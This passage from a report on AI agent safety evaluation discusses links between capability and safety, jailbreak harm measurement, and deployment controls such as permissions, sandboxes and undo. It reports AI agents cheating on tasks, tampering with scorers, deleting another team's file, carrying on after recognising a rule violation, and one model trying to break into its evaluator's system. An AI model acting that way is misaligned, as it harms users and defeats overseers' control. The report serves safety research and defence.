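R-Judge's official score, F1, obscures this. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct and recall is the share of unsafe records caught. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results.

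In R-Judge, models assess what another agent did. When the models had to choose their own response, the correlation with capability was weaker and less stable. In the table, higher safety scores indicate safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models behaved less safely.

| Safety score | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
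| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |
| AgentHarm | about +0.12 (18 models) | not tested |

The first two rows use MMLU and GPQA combined. Wang and colleagues don't state AgentHarm's own correlation with capability, but the scores they list for 18 models give a correlation of about +0.12 with GPQA. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B raises it to about +0.29. That model has the best AgentHarm score and one of the lowest GPQA scores, so some of its apparent safety may be incompetence.

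None of these figures is precise. The 95% interval for the blackmail and leaking result runs from −0.85 to +0.09 with 21 models and from −0.54 to +0.22 with 40, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Small groups of models can also produce high correlations by chance. Specificity on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but at 0.16 once they had tested 20. Their capability measure also covers only knowledge, and a measure of planning or tool use might correlate differently.

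The differences between developers are easier to see. Among models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones tended to behave more safely in these scenarios (a correlation of +0.59). Among Mistral's four, each more capable model behaved less safely than the last (−1.00). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but if capability generally led to safer behaviour, the results should not differ this much between companies.

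Models' propensity to help with harmful requests seems to carry over between similar tests. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm safety still correlated at +0.72 with refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks, although the interval was wide (+0.17 to +0.97). The tendency is specific to harmful requests, since AgentHarm safety's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13.

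Li and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement when they ran 12 models on four tests covering harmful requests, planted instructions and goal misalignment. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10 across the four rankings. If capability were the main thing improving all four scores, the rankings should have looked alike.

### Recognising a violation and going ahead

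AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters. The models were allowed to attack the target system but had to stay within the scope of the task. All five attempted to cheat in some runs. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. Li and colleagues report the same pattern from ODCV-Bench, where agents recognised that they were breaking a constraint and carried on.

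This is direct evidence for the objection, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. The models often wrote no reasoning about the forbidden action. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Some of the cheating is therefore a failure of recognition, and the runs don't provide separate estimates of r and p.

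AISI also found no clear trend with capability. The cheating rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI infers that training methods substantially affect cheating. However, a comparison of only five models could easily miss a real trend, because a rank correlation would have to be perfect to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

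Experiments that hold capability fixed are more informative. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning, and in 8.5% with a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure. The models were the same, so capability can't explain the fall. Some of it may reflect better recognition of cheating, because the instructions spelled out what counted. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning.

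A model that cheats on capability benchmarks will appear more capable than it is, which could create a false link between capability and cheating. In Kouremetis's results, the models given no warning passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

Other agents' behaviour can change a model's failure rate even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. One explanation is that they learned how to cheat from the record, which would be a gain in ability. To test whether the effect outlasted the example, Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted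 cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

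| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It adds that models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

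The small differences in the table may mean little. Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to 4 percentage points to the average, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

Capability could explain some of this spread. An agent that can finish a task honestly has less need to cheat, and among Google's three models, the two from the newer generation cheated less. But developers also change their training between generations, which may account for the difference. Greater capability could also increase cheating. The US standards agency NIST warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat.

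Squaring the rank correlation gives a rough limit, the share of the variation in ranks that a straight-line relationship with capability would account for. If cheating had a correlation of 0.71 with capability, as balanced accuracy on R-Judge did, capability would account for about half of the variation. It would account for less than a fifth if the correlation were no stronger than those in Wang and colleagues' table. The lower figure is the better guess because cheating is a form of behaviour, but the correlations in the table come from older models and different tests.

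An evaluator could get a better answer by counting cheating only on tasks that each model had solved honestly in other runs, so that a lack of skill could not explain the cheating. Impossible tasks would also be useful, because no model can finish them honestly. AISI ran one by accident when a configuration error made a task unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

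### Where more capability stops helping

Competence follows capability more closely than any other part of avoiding failures. It consists of understanding the request, entering the right amount and telling a dangerous action from a harmless one. A model's response to a violation it has recognised has no consistent relationship with capability, and varies with the developer, the instructions and what other agents are doing.

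The equation shows how much this matters. Suppose two agents each fail 30% of the time when they don't recognise the danger. When they do recognise it, the first fails 1% of the time and the second 20%. With a new generation of models, both agents then recognise the danger 95% of the time, up from 60%.

| | Failure rate at 60% recognition | Failure rate at 95% recognition |
|---|---|---|
| First agent (p = 1%) | 12.6% | 2.5% |
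| Second agent (p = 20%) | 24.0% | 20.5% |

The upgrade removes about four fifths of the first agent's failures but only about a seventh of the second's. After the upgrade, the second agent recognises the danger in more than nine in ten of the failures it still commits. Making it even better at recognising danger would therefore prevent few further failures, so its developer would have to change what the agent does once it recognises danger.

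## Harm when a model complies with a dangerous request

Training and filters make models refuse more harmful requests, but some attackers still get through. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American national-security think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 AISI took less than six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many different requests. The harm that follows depends on what the attacker can do with the answers.

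### What a success rate leaves out

Most jailbreak tests report a success rate, the share of harmful requests that a jailbroken model answers instead of refusing. Each success is a failure by the model, so the rate measures how well the model avoids failures. The harm from each failure doesn't affect the rate, which would be the same whether the model gave working instructions, repeated an encyclopedia article or made something up.

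To estimate the harm, evaluators also need to know how useful the answer is, who receives it and what that person could have done without it. What a model adds beyond the tools a person already has is called *uplift*. Let P₁ be the probability that the person causes the harm with the model's answer, P₀ the probability with existing tools only, and S the severity of the harm. If the answer doesn't change the severity, then

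added harm per answer = (P₁ − P₀) × S

Suppose a fraud costs its victim $10,000. A model's advice raises a beginner's chance of succeeding from 1% to 6%, and a professional's from 40% to 41%. The advice adds $500 of expected harm when the beginner uses it and $100 when the professional does. If a free website already gave beginners equally good advice, the model would add no expected harm by advising them.

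### How well AgentHarm's agents carried out crimes

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to score how well an agent carries out a harmful task, as well as whether it refuses. It has 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, which were expanded to 440 by varying how much detail and help the prompt gave. In one task, the agent has to find someone who forges passports and email them an order with the customer's details. The tools are imitations, so no real email is sent.

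Most of the score comes from fixed checks written by people, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email asks for a passport. An agent that completes part of a task gets partial credit.

This harm score combines both dimensions, because an agent that refuses at once scores zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also averaged the score over only the requests the agent didn't refuse. For comparison, they gave each agent harmless versions of the tasks, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport.

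| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals without a jailbreak | 85.2% | 48.9% |
| Refusals with a jailbreak | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Harm score with a jailbreak, all requests | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| Harm score with a jailbreak, requests not refused | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Score on harmless versions | 82.0% | 89.9% |

GPT-4o complied with 86.4% of the requests and scored 84.2% on those it complied with. As expected, the product of these two dimensions is its overall harm score of 72.7%.

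In this test, greater competence made a compliant agent more dangerous. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied, it performed criminal tasks as well as their lawful equivalents. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the criminal tasks, and its refusal training may be part of the reason. In some runs it started a harmful task but then did something else, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo made more ordinary mistakes, such as inventing inputs for tools and using them in the wrong order.

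The tasks are fairly easy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say completing them doesn't amount to a dangerous capability. The comparison between harmful and harmless tasks also uses only one jailbreak.

### The jailbreak tax

Other jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Grading bomb instructions takes rare expertise, so they made models refuse questions that are easy to grade. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs, which was enough to trigger refusals, and used the same problems reworded to be about unicorns as a control.

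Let U₀ be the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and Uⱼ the share that the jailbroken model answers correctly when it doesn't refuse. Then

jailbreak tax = (U₀ − Uⱼ) / U₀

Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. One jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while others barely reduced it. The size of the drop had no clear relationship with how often a jailbreak got an answer, so a jailbreak that nearly always got one could still get mostly wrong answers. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

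An average over all jailbreaks can be misleading, because attackers choose which one to use. If one jailbreak gets past the safeguards without making the model's answers worse, attackers can use it even if the other jailbreaks produce poor answers.

Nikolić and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in jailbroken Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and concluded that more capable models didn't lose less. Later evidence from Anthropic contradicts this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks against Claude models on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for longest. Even when jailbroken, it was more accurate on every set than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak.

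The two studies used different jailbreaks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

If the newer result holds, greater capability increases the harm from a jailbreak in two ways, because a stronger model starts out more accurate and loses a smaller share of its accuracy when jailbroken. Suppose a weaker model answers 50% of a set of questions correctly and a stronger one answers 80%. If the weaker model loses 33.1% of its accuracy and the stronger one loses 7.7%, the jailbroken models will answer about 33% and 74% correctly. The stronger model is 1.6 times as accurate as the weaker one before the jailbreak and 2.2 times as accurate after it.

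Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax, the drop in performance that a jailbreak causes, when they argue that a model is safe to release. The strongest jailbreak they tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and it got past Anthropic's filters in 92% to 100% of attempts on the three models that had them. However, they tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The tax may also persist on longer work, since jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% in a preliminary test on an agent task.

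### Checking whether a harmful answer is correct

Evaluators usually have no answer key for genuinely harmful requests, so they use a language model to grade the answers. These graders can mistake an answer that sounds dangerous for one that works. *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, by Yan, Sun and colleagues, describes a "hallucination loop", in which the jailbroken model makes up an answer and the grading model accepts it.

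In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort answers into five groups: refusals, irrelevant answers, answers too vague to help, incorrect answers and successes. A pass/fail grader can count everything except the refusals as a success. They checked by hand and found that a widely used GPT-4 grading method overestimated the success rate by 27% on average.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a grader that fact-checks a model's answers. It splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and works out which steps must come before others. A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how far someone could follow the whole procedure, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful jailbreak.

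One evaluation method rejected 58 of 245 multi-step answers (about 24%) that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51.0% of the sample from one benchmark, 34.7% from another, 22.1% from a third and none from the fourth. Nobody has independently established whether the original label or the new one was right in each disputed case.

Their grader still makes many mistakes. Wu and colleagues gave it 154 answers in which models had deliberately made errors instead of refusing. It accepted 42.2% of them, while five other graders accepted 57% to 96%. It also accepts instructions that are correct but too vague to follow, such as "tighten until secure". An inflated success rate therefore can't be corrected by a simple factor.

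For some requests, a model should be judged by whether it refuses rather than by whether its answer is correct. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse outright to help with a biological weapon, even if its answer would have been wrong. A wrong answer does less harm than a correct one, but it still counts as a failure because it shows that the safeguard didn't work.

### Whether the user can carry it out

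Even a correct answer does no harm until someone acts on it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) improved on pass/fail grading by using human ratings of both prompts and responses on a four-level scale from safe to high severity. Of the responses, 61% were rated less harmful than the prompt, 36% at the same level and 3% more harmful. But these ratings describe the text, and two equally alarming texts can differ greatly in how easily a reader could act on them.

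Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, add this missing step:

expected harm = severity × P(the user carries it out | the model's response)

The user's probability of success is estimated from the resources needed to carry out the plan, including money, expertise, equipment and time, on the assumption that plans requiring more resources are less likely to succeed. A language model rates the resources required and the severity of the harm on five-point scales, and people check the resource ratings.

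Models refused expensive plans more reliably than cheap ones of the same severity. At the middle severity level, one of OpenAI's open models complied with 34.4% of requests for the cheapest plans and none for the most expensive. People also tend to ask for cheap plans. Harmful prompts in two large collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average in four common benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. A model can therefore do well on the benchmarks and still comply with many of the harmful requests it is likely to receive.

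Chen and colleagues interpret this as poor calibration, but their formula leaves out uplift. Their example of a severe harm that is easy to carry out is a random stabbing, for which an attacker needs no advice. The easier a plan is, the more likely the user could have carried it out without the model, so P₀ is high as well as P₁. For a difficult plan, the model may supply expertise that the user lacked. A developer could reasonably put more effort into refusing help with nuclear weapons than the formula suggests, especially because a five-point scale can't show how much worse a nuclear attack is than a stabbing.

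### Weapons knowledge grows with capability

Ren and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Models that answer fewer questions correctly get higher safety scores. Ren and colleagues compared these scores with general capability across chat models, using the same rank correlation as for their other benchmarks.

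| Field | Correlation of safety score with capability |
|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% |

The negative signs mean that the more capable models had more knowledge of dangerous material. This is unsurprising, since a strong knowledge of biology includes the biology relevant to weapons.

For harmful requests, harm given a failure grows with capability, whereas ordinary mistakes become rarer as models improve. A developer that makes its model more capable but no more likely to refuse harmful requests should expect each successful jailbreak to do more damage.

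The correlations come from models available in 2024 and concern knowledge. Producing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practice as well as the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions about it. But there is similar evidence from the answers models give to harmful requests. *HarmProfile* (2026) sorts harmful outputs from leading models into 57 subcategories, and these outputs became more harmful and more varied as capability increased. The study used only one method of eliciting them and relied on language models as graders, so some of the increase could come from more convincing writing.

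### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is very good at hacking. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

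On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to CNAS, the administration said the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. These descriptions could both be accurate, because a credible report can show that the safeguards failed but not how much an attacker would gain.

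Anthropic also argued in its announcement that other models could do the same thing, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little uplift, because they could have used those models instead. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the two sides had no agreed way to test it.

To avoid more of these failures, Anthropic trained a new filter to block such requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. If the jailbreak offered little uplift, legitimate users had more of their requests refused for a small reduction in harm.

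### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). The levels run from CJS-0, which is informational only, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

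| Axis | What the score depends on | Dimension it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Harm given a failure |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | Harm given a failure |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | How often attackers succeed |
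| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | How often attackers try |

The last column is an interpretation, since Anthropic doesn't divide the axes this way. It shows that the scale combines harm per failure with the expected number of failures. Combining them is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but the final level doesn't measure either dimension on its own.

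Capability gain covers how useful the answer is and how skilled the person receiving it is. The top score requires output that is at the level of a domain expert or greatly speeds up an expert's work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to find the good ones. As with the jailbreak tax, unreliable answers leave the attacker with more of the work.

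Evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. The one exception to adding the scores is that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

This exception fits the expected-harm formula, in which a zero for any factor makes the product zero. Adding the other scores could fit the formula only if each score is a logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Anthropic describes the overall levels as "logarithmic in spirit" but doesn't say this about the individual axes, so two jailbreaks with the same total might differ considerably in expected harm.

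Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would get a higher level. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the level would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

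So an evaluator can't measure this kind of harm once and treat the result as a permanent property of the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly says of capability thresholds that what counts as advanced today may become common defensive practice.

However, a moving baseline can miss a large increase in attackers' capabilities when several models come out together. Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, and attackers can jailbreak all of them. Each model adds nothing beyond the other four, so each jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, even though attackers are much better off than they were a month earlier. A regulator would need to compare each model both with the tools available before the five releases, to measure the total increase, and with the current baseline, to see what fixing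 one model would achieve.

The choice of baseline also matters more if the developer makes it. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on other companies' models. This would have tested Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 directly. One of CNAS's four axes is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, although the preliminary agent result from Zhu and colleagues suggests the difference could be large.

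### Reducing what a successful jailbreak can obtain

Developers can lower this harm directly by making the model less useful for the dangerous task, for example by leaving the relevant material out of its training. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90% after ordinary training, or 80% if the developer left out material about cyberattacks.

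This kind of reduction persists after a jailbreak, because getting past a refusal can't restore knowledge that the model never learned. It is especially valuable for a model that people can download, since they can run it without the company's filters. But the reduction can be small compared with the improvement from one model generation to the next. In this invented example, the score would have risen by 60 points without the removal, and it still rises by 50 with it. Much of the skill needed for hacking is probably ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. An attacker may also be able to supply some of the missing material in the prompt.

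Another way to limit the harm is to use a filter that sends dangerous-looking requests to a less capable model. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that did this, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If the weaker model complies when it shouldn't, the attacker gets a less useful answer. A legitimate user whose request the filter flags by mistake still gets some help, so the mistake does less harm than a refusal would.

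The benefit depends on the filter recognising the request. Suppose a harmful answer does 100 units of damage if it comes from the strong model and 20 if it comes from the weaker one. If both models always comply and the filter sends 90% of harmful requests to the weaker model, the average damage is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 units. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that gets past the filter 95% of the time, the average rises to 96. This is a realistic concern because a jailbreak defeated Anthropic's filters in at least 92% of attempts. Removing dangerous material from the training data doesn't have this weakness, but it takes the knowledge away from people who would use it for defence.

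Both methods work better when they target abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. Anthropic now aims to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic is more willing to let Fable 5 find flaws that those models can easily find, because defenders can then fix them and attackers gain little. Anthropic will have to move this boundary as other models improve.

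Some of the harm is also outside the developer's control. CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak makes a new kind of cyberattack easier, the government could help strengthen the systems that attackers are likely to target. Once the owners of those systems have fixed a flaw, an attacker who learns about it from a model can do much less damage with it.

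## How permissions, reach and reversibility limit the harm of an agent's error

A company can do little about a phishing email once a fraudster has it, but it has much more control over the damage when its own agent makes a mistake on an ordinary task. The company decides which tools the agent has, how much money the agent can move, what to back up and who watches the logs, and it can change all of these without changing the model.

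Srivastava sorts deployment controls, the measures that work outside the model's judgment, into four groups. *AI authority* is an inventory of everything the agent can do, with limits that hold regardless of what the model writes. *Exposure control* limits the size, rate, scope and duration of a failure and keeps it recoverable. *Harm detection* finds harmful effects, as well as technical errors, soon enough for a named person to act. *Human mediation* lets people intervene, provided they have the necessary information, time, skill and authority, so a reviewer who can't block or reverse an action doesn't count as a control.

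These controls mostly lower two factors in the expected-harm formula: the chance that a failure causes harm and the severity of that harm. They do this by limiting four properties of the configured system.

| Property | Mechanisms | What to measure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Least privilege, allow and deny rules, approval | Forbidden actions that succeed when the agent attempts them | Percentage of attempts |
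| Reach | Sandboxes, rate limits, spending limits | The most that one error can affect before it stops | Dollars, records or accounts |
| Reversibility | Staged commits, snapshots, undo | Actions that staff can fully reverse, and the time and work lost in doing so | Percentage of actions; hours |
| Time to halt | Monitoring, automatic stops | Time from the first harmful action to the last | Seconds or minutes |

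*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates the severity of agent failures on similar factors: the scope of the harm, whether it can be reversed, how autonomous the agent is, and whether anyone could detect the problem before harm occurs. The ratings are illustrative judgments. Measurements in dollars or minutes would let a company compare two versions of the same agent.

### What the agent may do

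Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. A refund agent, for example, needs to read the current customer's orders and issue small refunds. If it has no permission to delete records, it can't delete the customer database, however badly it misreads a request.

To enforce this, a separate program checks each action the agent proposes against the rules, then forwards it to the tool or rejects it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes such a system. The program has to check the details of the action as well as the name of the tool, because a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund use the same tool. In Srivastava's example, the company's server also restricts every account query to the logged-in customer, and the model can't loosen that restriction.

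When an agent can delegate work, Srivastava requires that the delegate hold no authority that the delegator lacks. Otherwise the refund agent could get the database deleted by asking another agent to do it.

Deciding which permissions a task requires is harder than enforcing that decision. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe software that runs an agent's actions and releases only the login credentials needed for each request. The software identifies the service by searching the request for matching words, so "tell my landlord on Slack that the bank transfer is late" could release the bank credentials as well as Slack's, though the task needs only Slack's. Patil and colleagues note that setting permissions by hand gives stronger guarantees, while having a model choose them works better for new tasks.

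Letting the model decide how to use broad permissions works badly under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, with five planted attacks for each. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agents chose one step at a time and in 79.05% when they planned first. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, possibly because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. Four models are too few to establish that trend, but the high success rates show why Srivastava wants limits outside the model.

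A company can also require a person to approve some actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate with three stages. It blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, allows anything on a list of low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. If the gate sends people too many actions, they start approving them without reading.

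*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking actions beforehand to stopping the agent when something goes wrong. This is reasonable for code edits, which programmers can usually undo, but interrupting an agent after it has emailed a customer does not undo the email. A company with limited staff time should therefore use it to approve the actions that nobody can undo.

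### How much one error can touch

A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of a computer or network. Huang and Zhou recommend nested layers of containment. The innermost layer separates the agent's running code from other programs. The next restricts which files the agent can open, and another restricts which servers it can contact. The outer layers limit how often it can call other software and cap what it can spend.

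The outer layers matter because individually harmless actions can add up to serious damage. A single $50 refund would pass any sensible check, but two hundred mistaken ones cost $10,000.

Suppose the payment server rejects refunds above $50 and accepts at most 20 a minute. A fault makes the agent refund every order it sees, and an employee halts it after 10 minutes. Then

maximum loss = refund limit × refunds per minute × minutes until halt = $50 × 20 × 10 = $10,000

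If the server also enforces a daily cap of $500, the agent can lose no more than that in a day. At full speed, it reaches the cap after ten refunds, which takes 30 seconds, and the server rejects the rest.

Neither maximum depends on the model, because neither is calculated from any property of the model. A more capable model might trigger the fault less often, but the limit on the loss when the fault occurred would be the same. This assumes that the model can't get around the server's check, which is less certain for models that are very good at hacking.

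The cap also has to cover everything that can fail together. If the company runs 100 copies of the agent, each with its own $500 cap, a shared fault can cost $50,000 in a day. A cap that resets at midnight lets the agent lose $1,000 in a couple of minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. If nobody notices the fault for 30 days, the capped agent can lose $15,000, which is more than the uncapped agent lost in 10 minutes.

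A spending cap doesn't limit other kinds of harm. An agent with a $500 cap could still email the customer list to a stranger. Its reach for that error is the number of customer records it can read, which the company can reduce by letting it open only one account at a time.

Rate limits reduce harm by giving people more time to react. One of Syed and colleagues' examples is an agent caught in a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to other software. At 20 calls a minute, those calls would take more than eight hours, so an employee who noticed the loop within the first hour could prevent most of them.

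OpenAI has put a much stricter limit on the reach of models it is still developing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its frontier models in sandboxed environments with no live internet access. As long as the isolation holds, a model's error can't damage an outside website. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company uses its strongest models to search for gaps in the isolation.

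### Whether anyone can undo it

Patil and colleagues proposed undo as a way to let agents act without a person checking every step. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. Judging afterwards is only acceptable if a bad result can be reversed or does limited damage. Their software, GoEX, therefore offers undo where possible. Where an action can't be undone, it offers *damage confinement*, such as permission to read emails but not send them.

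Databases already have a dependable way to undo changes. A *staged commit* keeps the agent's changes provisional until a person accepts them. If the person rejects them, the database returns to its previous state. GoEX can use this method, but doing so slows the database, and other users may have to wait until the person decides.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of an earlier state. GoEX uses Git, a program that records successive versions of files, to restore a folder after a mistake. Git can't restore anything outside the folder it tracks, so GoEX also confines the agent to that folder. Snapshots of large folders can take up a lot of storage.

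The method that uses the fewest resources is to run an opposite action, such as adding back a record that the agent deleted. GoEX can prompt the model to write this reversing action, then test it on a small copy of the database. But the opposite action isn't always obvious. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete a message" doesn't fully reverse "send a message", because the delete command may also need the number of messages to remove. A reversal written by the model also depends on the model's judgment, so it falls outside Srivastava's definition of a deployment control unless the company has checked it in advance. Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how much damage any of these methods prevents.

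Srivastava sorts actions into four classes of reversibility:

- R0: the action has no external effect.
- R1: software can reverse it automatically.
- R2: people can reverse it only with effort or compensation.
- R3: nobody can reverse it.

For the refund agent, looking up the refund policy is R0. Changing an address is R1 if the database keeps the old one. A refund to the wrong person is probably R2, since the company would have to ask for the money back. Showing one customer's data to another is R3.

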